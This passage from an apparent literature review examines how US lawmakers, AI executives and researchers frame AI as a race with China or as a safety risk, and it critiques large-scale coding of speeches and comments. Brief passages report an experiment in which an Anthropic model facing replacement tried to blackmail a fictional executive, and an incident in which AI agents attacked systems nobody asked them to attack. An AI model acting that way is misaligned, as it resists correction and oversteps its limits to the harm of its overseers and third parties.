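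The industry's share of the witnesses is uncertain. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people. Leach labels eight of them only as tech industry. Adding those with a second label, such as academia, makes 11, and adding former employees makes 13. The share is therefore between 38 and 62 percent, depending partly on whether industry includes Yoshua Bengio, a university scientist who had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

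Leach writes as a critic of the industry, treating many of the promised benefits as hype and arguing that AI models copy human work without knowing or learning anything. That view is hard to reconcile with later results. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

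The critical stance also led Leach to look mainly for beliefs about progress and industry's version of the public interest. Danger is not among the three themes, although the safety frame is present in the transcripts and Leach quotes Altman's fear of causing "significant harm to the world".

Some passages allow a different reading from Leach's. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach takes this as a sign that Blumenthal had accepted AI as inevitable. But Blumenthal also complained that the gold rush had no rules and few law enforcers, which sounds like an argument for regulation. Leach is the sole author and describes no second coder, so nobody knows how often another reader would have disagreed.

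### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified at the first of those hearings, in May 2023, and returned to the Senate two years later. His written statements, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) and *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), allow an unusually clear comparison.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Judiciary subcommittee, Democratic chair | Commerce Committee, Republican chair |
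| Hearing title | "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | "Winning the AI Race" |
| Main problem | Powerful models may be unsafe or misused | America may lack the infrastructure to lead |
| Remedy | Safety requirements, testing and international cooperation | More chips, data, energy and supercomputers |
| Licensing | The government should consider it for the most capable models | Not mentioned |
| China | Not named | Not named |

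Altman's 2023 statement is mostly optimistic. He wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's tools "vastly outweigh the risks" and described students, blind people and a dyslexic landscaper who used them. But he also discussed disinformation, cyberattacks, children's safety, false answers and lost jobs. He asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", and suggested that policymakers examine oversight by an international body. He mentioned American leadership only briefly.

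By 2025 Altman had cut his discussion of safety to a short paragraph and a few passing remarks. He now wrote that a bright future depended on "an American-led version of AI" prevailing over "an authoritarian one". He said that "infrastructure is destiny" and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure in the United States, which he had announced with President Trump and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank. He had combined the rivalry frame with the opportunity frame, and the remedy he proposed would help his company.

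According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Altman told senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had called it vital that companies follow safety requirements that included testing before release. He still favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and thought federal technical standards were unnecessary but possibly helpful.

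Much else had changed between the two hearings:

- The committee and its chair were different, and the new title invited witnesses to explain how to win.
- Republicans had taken the Senate and the White House, and Trump wanted to remove what he saw as barriers to innovation.
- In 2023 Altman sat beside Montgomery and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor. In 2025 the other witnesses were executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave.
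- ChatGPT had grown from a six-month-old novelty into a product with 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI needed huge amounts of power and computing.
- Regulation had become less hypothetical, with state legislatures pursuing rules of their own.

The transcript shows the chair's influence on Altman's testimony. The chair, Senator Ted Cruz, opened by contrasting American entrepreneurial freedom with the "command and control policies of Europe". Altman said that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script. He told a story about growing up with a computer in St. Louis, then added that he didn't want to live in Europe either, though his written statement never mentions Europe.

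Several explanations fit Altman's two testimonies equally well. He may have changed his mind, told each committee what it wanted to hear, or followed his company's interests. He may also have liked regulation in principle but disliked the forms it was taking. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the same two committees, but comparing his statements would leave the same explanations open. OpenAI's written submission to the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 would be a better check because it wasn't addressed to either committee.

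VandeHei and Allen report a third statement, a public memo from November 2026 in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, which is much closer to Altman's position in 2023 than to his position in 2025. Trump was still president, so the change of administration cannot explain the whole pattern. The other explanations remain possible, because AI had become far more capable and a public memo is a different kind of record from testimony.

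### Two fears at one hearing

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing on AI that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held seven weeks after Altman's second appearance. The chair, Republican John Moolenaar, said that the country was in "a new Cold War" and asked for airtight export controls. Such language was almost guaranteed at a committee created to study competition with China, but members and witnesses also talked a surprising amount about AI that escapes human control.

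They disagreed about how the two fears fitted together.

| Speaker | Relation between the two fears | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Mahnken, defense analyst | Too much fear of AI could let China overtake America | Keep moving, but responsibly |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | America must win the race and also get safety right | Deny China chips; test models at home |
| Mark Beall, AI Policy Network | There are two races: one with China and one of "humanity against time" | Compete, test for loss of control, and consider narrow talks with China |
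| Raja Krishnamoorthi, senior Democrat | Neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it is safe | A safety law for advanced AI; no Chinese models in government |

Clark described an experiment in which an Anthropic model, facing replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional executive. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He saw the danger of losing control as another reason to keep powerful chips from China. Beall wanted export controls too, but he thought the US and Chinese governments should discuss how to prevent disaster if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. A coder who marked the loss-of-control and China frames wherever they occurred would give Clark and Beall the same labels and miss this difference.

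Krishnamoorthi moved within a minute or so from the fear that AI will escape human control to the fear that China will control it. He showed a clip from *The Matrix*, in which people fight machines that have broken free, and then warned that China was trying to dominate human-level AI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". The first fear is a reason for restraint everywhere, while the second is often used to argue that the US should move faster. He returned to restraint when he promised a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require advanced AI to be aligned with human values.

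He was still working on that bill. He and Moolenaar introduced a different one that day, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. Members had voiced both fears, but the bill the chair introduced addressed the fear of the rival.

Members also discussed unrelated laws in terms of rivalry with China. When Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI regulation, Representative Darin LaHood asked how that debate related to winning the competition. Beall replied that thousands of state bills would slow American companies, but that the public wanted federal guardrails. LaHood had acknowledged consumer protection, but in questioning Mahnken he judged the issue by whether the country would win.

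Other members went further on safety. Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, quotes Democrat Jill Tokuda asking whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system. Seth Moulton, also a Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Republican Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

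This committee can be expected to talk about China, so mentions of safety concerns are more informative than how much it talks about rivalry. According to Transformer, such awareness of safety would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Checking that would mean reading the committee's earlier AI hearings in the same way and noting which witnesses it invited, since the choice of witnesses affects which topics come up. Beall, for example, raised his two races in testimony the committee had requested.

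### Worries that crossed party lines

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, who took part, describes a long exchange of anxieties, although the roundtable's title suggested a discussion of national strength. Of the eight members it names, all four Democrats and three of the four Republicans raised a worry.

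Republican Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress failed to prepare for the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, expected AI to cure diseases but had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. The fourth Republican, Eric Burlison, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

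These members had different fears. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about pornographic images made with someone's likeness. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was concerned about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Republican, worried that a military AI model might object on moral grounds and stop American forces from taking lethal action. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, objected to the Trump administration's use of AI in its war with Iran. A broad safety category could include all four concerns, even though McGuire and Ansari would probably want opposite changes to military AI.

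The timing may explain part of the alarm. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it was offering only to selected customers because it could break into major institutions' computer systems, and many members brought it up. One roundtable held so soon afterward is weak evidence of a lasting shift, but it does show that members of both parties talked about safety. The experts were calmer. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not expect AI to kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Beall, who was also on this panel, warned that the country could lose its advantage if it did not act on national security.

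### Doubts about the race phrase

Some lawmakers had begun to tire of hearing AI described as a race. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, published in the same month, quotes Republican Blake Moore, who told a House hearing in January that the phrase had become commonplace. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and asked what strategies the country had. Without denying that there was a race, Moore doubted that the phrase helped Congress decide what to do.

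Other speakers in the article bear him out, because they drew very different conclusions from the race:

- Republican Brett Guthrie used it in support of a bill that would let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process critical minerals.
- Republican Andy Barr wanted more coal to power data centers.
- Republican Brian Mast backed a bill requiring security features that would verify where exported chips were.
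- Democrat Gregory Meeks accused the Trump administration of giving up America's advantage by allowing some chip exports to China, and promoted his own bill to restrict sales.
- The administration itself argued that winning required freeing companies from red tape.

Meeks and the administration both said that America had to lead, but they disagreed about whether to sell chips to China. A high count of rivalry language would not have predicted which of them would prevail. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, called the race framing "incomplete" and said that people used it to advance policies, such as faster construction and federal preemption of state law, that should be judged on their own merits.

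This habit is older than ChatGPT. Roll Call notes that Cruz warned against ceding AI leadership to China and Russia when he chaired a subcommittee hearing in 2016, so his position in 2025 was less of a change than Altman's.

### Executives ask to go slower

Anthropic had used the rivalry frame for some time before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, described access to advanced chips and the tools to make them as the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage. Amodei had earlier dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable, arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going.

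Staff at AI companies acted first, signing a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who signed it. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming growth in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In the terms of securitization theory, he presents the race itself as a threat to human survival.

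In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

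He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

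The essay kept the rivalry frame. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would preserve America's lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted action against smuggling and remote access to data centers. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

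The two halves of the plan are compatible because, if chip controls hold China back, American companies can spend more time on safety without falling behind. Beall had similarly said at the June 2025 hearing that what mattered was the two countries' relative speed.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI's role in building its successors, and government power over the pace of development. He still rejected a pause, giving as his first reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China.

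| | Anthropic before September 2026 | Amodei's two essays |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stressed | China may close the gap | AI may advance faster than people can control it |
| Main cause | Access to American and allied chips | AI that helps build AI, and commercial competition |
| Main remedy | Export controls | Outside evaluators and limits on pace |
| Role of China | The rival to stay ahead of | A rival to stay ahead of and a necessary partner |

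The table makes the change clearer but simplifies it, since Clark's testimony shows that Anthropic also warned about loss of control before September. Amodei made safety his main frame and kept the rivalry frame as a limit on how much slowing he would accept. A researcher who coded only his call to slow down would conclude that he had given up on the race, while coding only the passages on China would show no change.

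In VandeHei and Allen's account, other executives put less emphasis on a rival. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it vastly exceeded their understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact based on human control of AI. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation. These are brief summaries of longer statements, so the speakers may still have used the rivalry frame in the full versions.

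### The replies

Trump rejected the September proposal by framing AI as a race. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump and accused Amodei of helping China, despite Amodei's reassurances about the American lead.

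The same reassurances drew criticism from China. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan also cites researchers interviewed by the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he tried to slow it down. Liu Shaoshan said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. His claim is close to what securitization theorists would predict.

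Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei asserted the danger more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asked how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. He also saw a tension in the argument, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, Americans may not be able to control it either. Amodei's answer is that the time gained by slowing down would help them keep control.

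Other critics focused on the company's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from limits that apply to everyone. In response to the November essay, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor established firms. He argued that large companies could absorb the costs but makers of small custom models could not. His objection was about competition among American companies, so opposition to the safety frame does not always rely on rivalry with China.

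The industry's most prominent executives changed their public message faster than the government changed its response. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but VandeHei and Allen found that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

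### What word counts miss and quotations distort

A simple dictionary search would miss the rivalry frame in Altman's two written statements. The word "China" appears in neither, and the only match for "AI race" in the 2025 statement is in the committee's title at the top of the page. A reader would recognize the frame because Altman asked for an American-led AI to prevail over an authoritarian one. A search would also count Gao and Moore as users of race language, although Gao wanted to slow the race and Moore thought the phrase was wearing out.

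Close readers can also see how a speaker uses one frame to support or limit another. Clark used the danger of losing control to argue for denying China chips, while Amodei used the danger from China to limit how far companies should slow down. Under most codebooks, coders would give both men's statements the same two labels. Researchers could preserve the difference by adding a field for which concern supplies the goal and which limits it.

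The weakness of close reading is that a writer can support almost any story with accurate quotations. A writer covering the June 2025 hearing could quote Moolenaar on the new Cold War to show a committee preparing for a long conflict, or Johnson and Tokuda to show one beginning to recognize the danger of uncontrolled AI. Transformer openly presented its selection as "eye-popping excerpts", and its writer admitted that his optimism might be wishful thinking. Journalists looking for a striking line will also choose Crane's question about destruction over Burlison's about attracting business to congressional districts.

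Researchers can limit selective quotation by deciding which passages to compare before they read them. They might record, from every witness's opening statement, the first problem named, the first action requested and any mention of another country. If two people code the passages independently, the researchers can quote examples of a pattern both coders found, along with at least one passage that does not fit it.

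## Large-scale counts of legislators' speeches and company submissions

Close reading can show how a speaker uses a frame but not how common the frame is, so other researchers have used language models to sort thousands of speeches and letters. Their counts cover many more people and countries, though the largest deals only with AI and work.

### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Argentina, Germany, Kenya, Taiwan and the United States. The researchers chose parliaments whose official records they could recover speech by speech, so the sample is broad but not representative of all legislatures. They focused on debates in the full chamber and on the lower house of two-chamber parliaments. The sample therefore excludes American committee hearings and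 Bernie Sanders's Senate speeches about job losses.

The researchers first used word lists in many languages to find speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies. They kept the lists broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could remove irrelevant ones later. This gave them 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check each speech in its original language and identify those that connected AI with work, which left 5,317. Of these, 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by discussing wages or employee monitoring. The rest made a looser connection, such as a remark about productivity.

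The model could assign each speech up to two diagnostic frames (threat and opportunity) and up to two of four response frames: compensation, training, enablement and investment, and regulation and restriction. The researchers did not tell the model the speaker's party, though a speech often reveals it.

They compared its labels with those of two human coders.

| | Lead coder, 538 speeches | Second coder, 190 mostly difficult speeches |
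|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: is the speech about AI and work? | 97.8% | 85.8% |
| Cohen's kappa for the same question | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| F1: threat or opportunity | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1: response | 0.88 | 0.83 |

These scores are good, and well above most of those in earlier studies of AI frames, but they do not measure how many relevant speeches the word lists missed. The F1 scores also pool all the labels, so the model could do badly on a rare frame without lowering them much. The 728 speeches come from 33 countries, an average of 22 per country, which is too few to tell whether the model made more mistakes in some languages or with some parties. As the tests of LLM coding showed, errors that differ between groups can create an apparent gap where none exists.

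### More talk of investment than of protection

Enablement and investment made up 55.2 percent of the responses speakers mentioned. To find out what speakers meant by each frame, Chueri and Törnberg used software to group short summaries of the speeches, and people then named the groups.

| Frame | Main subjects within it |
|---|---|
| Threat | Lost jobs and income 53.1%; control at work 19.5%; falling behind in the AI economy 14.8%; skills gaps 12.5% |
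| Opportunity | Competitiveness and innovation 37.8%; productivity, new jobs and relief of labor shortages 34.9%; infrastructure and skills make up the rest |
| Enablement and investment (55.2% of responses) | Growth and national investment 39.1%; adoption and public-sector capacity 31.3%; infrastructure and industrial strategy 17.2%; help for small firms 12.4% |
| Regulation and restriction (21.8%) | Copyright, creative work and media 36.1%; safeguards against job loss 27.2%; rules compatible with innovation 23.7%; algorithmic management and human oversight 13.0% |
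| Training (20.6%) | Retraining employees 45.6%; AI talent and research 28.9%; schools and future skills 25.5% |
| Compensation (2.3%) | Income support 64.0%; shorter working hours 36.0% |

Political economists who study automation have usually started with the people who lose their jobs and asked how governments compensate them. Legislators have hardly begun to debate compensation for people who lose jobs to AI. The model identified only 125 mentions of compensation, and even if it missed as many again, compensation would still account for less than 5 percent of responses. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have created a large enough group of losers to organize politics around. If so, that share could change quickly once layoffs become visible.

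Talk of rivalry is hard to find in these figures because competitiveness is counted as an opportunity and falling behind as a threat. About a seventh of the threat talk concerned having too little AI, so it should not all be read as a call for caution.

The figures are also of little use for judging AI policy outside the workplace. In 2023, 18.0 percent of the speeches that the word lists found were about work, and by early 2026 the share was still only 33.8 percent. A speech calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, or for limits on models that might escape control, would have been excluded unless it also mentioned work. Legislators could be enthusiastic about AI at work and frightened of it elsewhere without the figures showing the difference.

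### Differences between parties and countries

Some parliaments are gloomier than others and some parties speak much more often, so a simple average would be misleading. Chueri and Törnberg grouped speeches by party, country and year, counted how many in each group carried a frame, and fitted a hierarchical model. If p is the probability that a speech carries the frame, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + year + party family + country + individual party

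Each term on the right raises or lowers the odds. The last two are random effects, so the model pulls their estimates toward the average when there is little evidence. If a small green party gave two speeches and both were alarmed, the model would still estimate the party's probability of giving an alarmed speech at less than 100%.

Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work, and fewer than a third mentioned an opportunity. Of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 percent mentioned an opportunity and about a third mentioned a threat, with some mentioning both. Social democrats mentioned the two about equally often, while greens mentioned threats more often than opportunities.

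When discussing AI, radical-right politicians mostly talked about national strength and competitiveness, as other right-wing parties did. This is surprising, since earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, and its politicians could have warned those voters about AI.

Speakers who described a threat tended to ask for regulation, and those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly asked for investment. This supports Benford and Snow's point that a diagnosis limits which solutions seem reasonable. But the same model coded both the description and the request in each speech, and it might sometimes have labeled a speech as describing a threat because the speaker asked for regulation. The radical left was the only party family that mainly wanted regulation. Greens divided evenly between regulation and investment, and social democrats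 leaned toward investment despite their worries.

Investment may appeal to the left because it often means public spending. Training was about equally popular in every party family, probably because it suits almost any view of AI. A British Labour speaker, for example, acknowledged that AI would displace workers and offered free AI training.

Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to favor investment and somewhat less likely to favor regulation. These differences were smaller than those between ideologies, and Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office causes them.

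Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were relatively inclined to see AI as a threat, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly toward seeing it as an opportunity. Investment was the most common response in most countries. The comparisons include any country with at least 25 clear diagnoses and 20 clear responses. With 25 speeches, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a country's exact rank means little.

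### Mentions, witnesses and a missing count

The annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has tracked how often legislators mention AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports 1,889 mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times as many as in 2016.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Chueri and Törnberg used broader search terms and found an average of about 5,800 speeches a year in fewer than half as many countries as the AI Index covers. They also calculated the share of all speeches that were about AI and related technologies, whereas the AI Index figures are raw counts. That share rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026.

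The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress but has no new count of mentions. There were 18 witnesses in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the one that began in 2025, the share from industry rose from 13 to 37 percent. Government witnesses fell from 35 to 10 percent and academics from 26 to 15 percent. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although the "other" category, which includes nonprofits, was slightly larger at 38 percent.

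The early percentages are consistent with a total of only 23 witnesses, three of them from industry, so the comparison relies on very few early witnesses. The change could still affect the mix of frames, as could the subjects of the hearings. From 2017 to 2025, 74 witnesses appeared at hearings on national security and defense, and 113 at hearings on general AI governance.

No published study appears to count rivalry and safety frames across the congressional hearings of 2025 or 2026. The closest is Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), which summarizes an automated topic analysis of 28 hearings held in 2023. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats were far more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry coalition. Its summary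 gives no percentages, and the analysis counts topics, which are only a rough guide to frames.

*C-QUERI* (2025) introduces a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, which gives researchers better material for a proper count. The dataset is designed for comparing the parties, and the majority with the minority. Because members of both parties question the same witnesses, a researcher could separate a member's choice of frame from the chair's choice of subject. That would help with hearings such as "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", whose title Roll Call reported in 2026.

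### Scoring every member of Congress

In January 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong published *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of what every member of Congress had said about AI, which cost about $300. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for the members' statements, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored each member on how seriously they took AGI (artificial general intelligence), how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

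The China scale ran from 0 to 100:

- 0 meant that the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant;
- 50 meant that China was one reason among others for the member's position;
- 100 meant that China was the only reason and that the member saw an AI race as a serious concern.

The writer concluded that most members had China in mind when they talked about AI, and that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to think only of China. Concern about existential risk was uncommon, and most of the members who scored highest on it were Democrats. Whether members took AGI seriously had no obvious connection to their party.

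The writer estimated that roughly 20 legislators took AGI seriously and named 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The writer described six of the Republicans and one of the Democrats, Elissa Slotkin, as concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China. Republican Nancy Mace said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Another Republican, Josh Hawley, was among those who worried about safety. Belief in very powerful AI is therefore a poor predictor of which frame a politician will use.

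The China score measures how exclusively a member focuses on China, not how strong that interest is. A senator who gives weekly speeches about beating China but also worries about jobs should score around 50, while one whose only remark was about China could score 100.

Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the writer left them out of the charts. A claim about "most" of the remaining 384 or so could therefore describe as few as 193 people, or 36 percent of all members. Those without quotes may have no opinion, or may have said something in a hearing that a web search did not find. Some of the named members had also said little. For example, the writer placed Jill Tokuda among those worried about safety but noted that the evidence was very limited.

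The scoring adds further noise. When GPT-4o gave some probability to several scores, the program averaged them, weighted by probability, so an even split between 30 and 90 became 60. A score of 60 may therefore reflect uncertainty between two very different positions rather than a moderate one. The writer checked every quote in the post and many others, found at least one minor error in Claude's work, and thought a sample of the scores looked reasonable, but did not systematically compare the scores with those of human coders.

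For NOTUS's 2026 article *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur gathered statements and bills by hand and classified 256 members as positive, critical or mixed. She then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. One was Dave Min, whose original classification was based on his warning at the April roundtable about a possible revolution. His office replied with a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that the legislator was very positive.

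The changes affected about 9 percent of the 134 Democrats in the survey. In the final version nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical, so the first version would have put the figure at nearly 70 percent. The new labels are not necessarily more accurate, because a press office has reasons to avoid sounding hostile to AI. NOTUS notes that AI companies and their allies were spending heavily on the elections. Min may have meant both statements, and a program that found only the first would have oversimplified his position.

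Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive in the final version, and fewer than 15 percent of either party disagreed with the majority of their colleagues who had taken a side. This clear partisan split is compatible with *What Washington Says About AGI*, because being critical of AI is different from expecting AGI. The two surveys also used different standards for how much evidence is enough. Mathur could classify fewer than half the members, while Claude found usable quotes for nearly three-quarters.

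These scores are probably good enough to find the most outspoken members and to compare large groups, but they are much less reliable for a single member who has said little. A reader of the LessWrong post who had recently started working in policy warned that politicians who say they are concerned about an issue may vote against every bill that addresses it.

### Ten thousand letters to the White House

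Companies and citizens submitted comments when the Trump administration asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. The official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses to the request, which ran from February 6 to March 15, 2025. The request framed the plan as a way to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation, so anyone who wanted AI to develop more slowly had to start by disputing its premise.

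For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to sort the full set. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital firms or groups, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

The researchers classified the full set using six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. They first compared GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched about 99 percent of the time for type of institution and about 85 percent for worldviews. They chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then refined the instructions and asked for two worldviews per comment. They corrected a few errors by hand but report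 no accuracy score against human coders.

The instructions divide the rivalry frame between two labels. "Compete with China" is a typical phrase for an accelerationist, but the model was told to treat an emphasis on American leadership in international competition as a sign of a national security hawk. The safety frame is spread across at least three labels, because safety advocates worry about catastrophe, responsible AI advocates about bias and accountability, and public interest groups about rights. Getting a clean count of either frame would require coding the comments again.

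The model also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. These included a request for data centers in Utah and a statement that AI had no place in America's future, though the second is arguably a view about policy. That left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included private individuals, universities, trade associations and banks.

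The close reading is more informative about what organizations wanted.

| | Technology companies and investors | Advocacy groups and academic centers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of safety | Mostly a technical matter for standards and testing | Also fairness, rights and accountability |
| State AI laws | A federal law should override them | States should be free to experiment |
| Accountability | Mostly voluntary standards | Audits for bias and legal remedies for people harmed |
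| National security | A reason to build and adopt American AI | Should not dominate AI policy |

Companies agreed that America should lead but disagreed about how. Carvão and colleagues classify OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, while IBM and Microsoft emphasize trust more. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly, and one, True Ventures, called mandatory assessments of algorithms "a gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the main exception on safety and wanted the government to be able to require tests for national security risks.

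Two companies used rivalry with China to support opposite policies. Meta argued that restricting the export of open model weights would weaken the United States and help its rivals. Anthropic wanted restrictions on certain weights, along with tighter controls on chips. A keyword search would also have trouble with the word "safety", since True Ventures proposed a "SAFETY Act for AI" to limit companies' liability.

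In its submission, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of regulations could slow innovation and undermine American leadership, and asked for federal law to override state rules. The company sent it about two months before Sam Altman's May 2025 testimony, the second of his two Senate appearances, so he had not adopted that message just to please Ted Cruz's committee. He may still have been adapting to the new administration, which had asked about dominance in its request for submissions.

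### Whose comments count?

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, universities and other organizations, about 7.5 percent of the total. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried that AI developers were infringing copyright. Organizations had a wider range of concerns. Many asked for AI education, more electricity and closer cooperation between government and industry, and they disagreed about whether the government should concentrate on innovation or on guardrails.

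This division helps explain the civil society category. Carvão and colleagues told their model to prefer the "public interest AI" label when a comment was about fairness to creators. A novelist's complaint that a company had stolen her books could therefore get the same label as a civil rights group's complaint about biased lending, although the two might want quite different laws.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used topic modeling and found a similar gap. Individuals wrote about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The researchers compared the comments with the final plan and concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

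A minimum length for comments can exclude almost all individuals from a study. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They were studying the evidence people cited, so they removed comments shorter than two pages. This excluded 10,452 comments, about 80 percent of them from individuals. After they also removed mass campaigns and unsuitable files, 2,664 comments remained.

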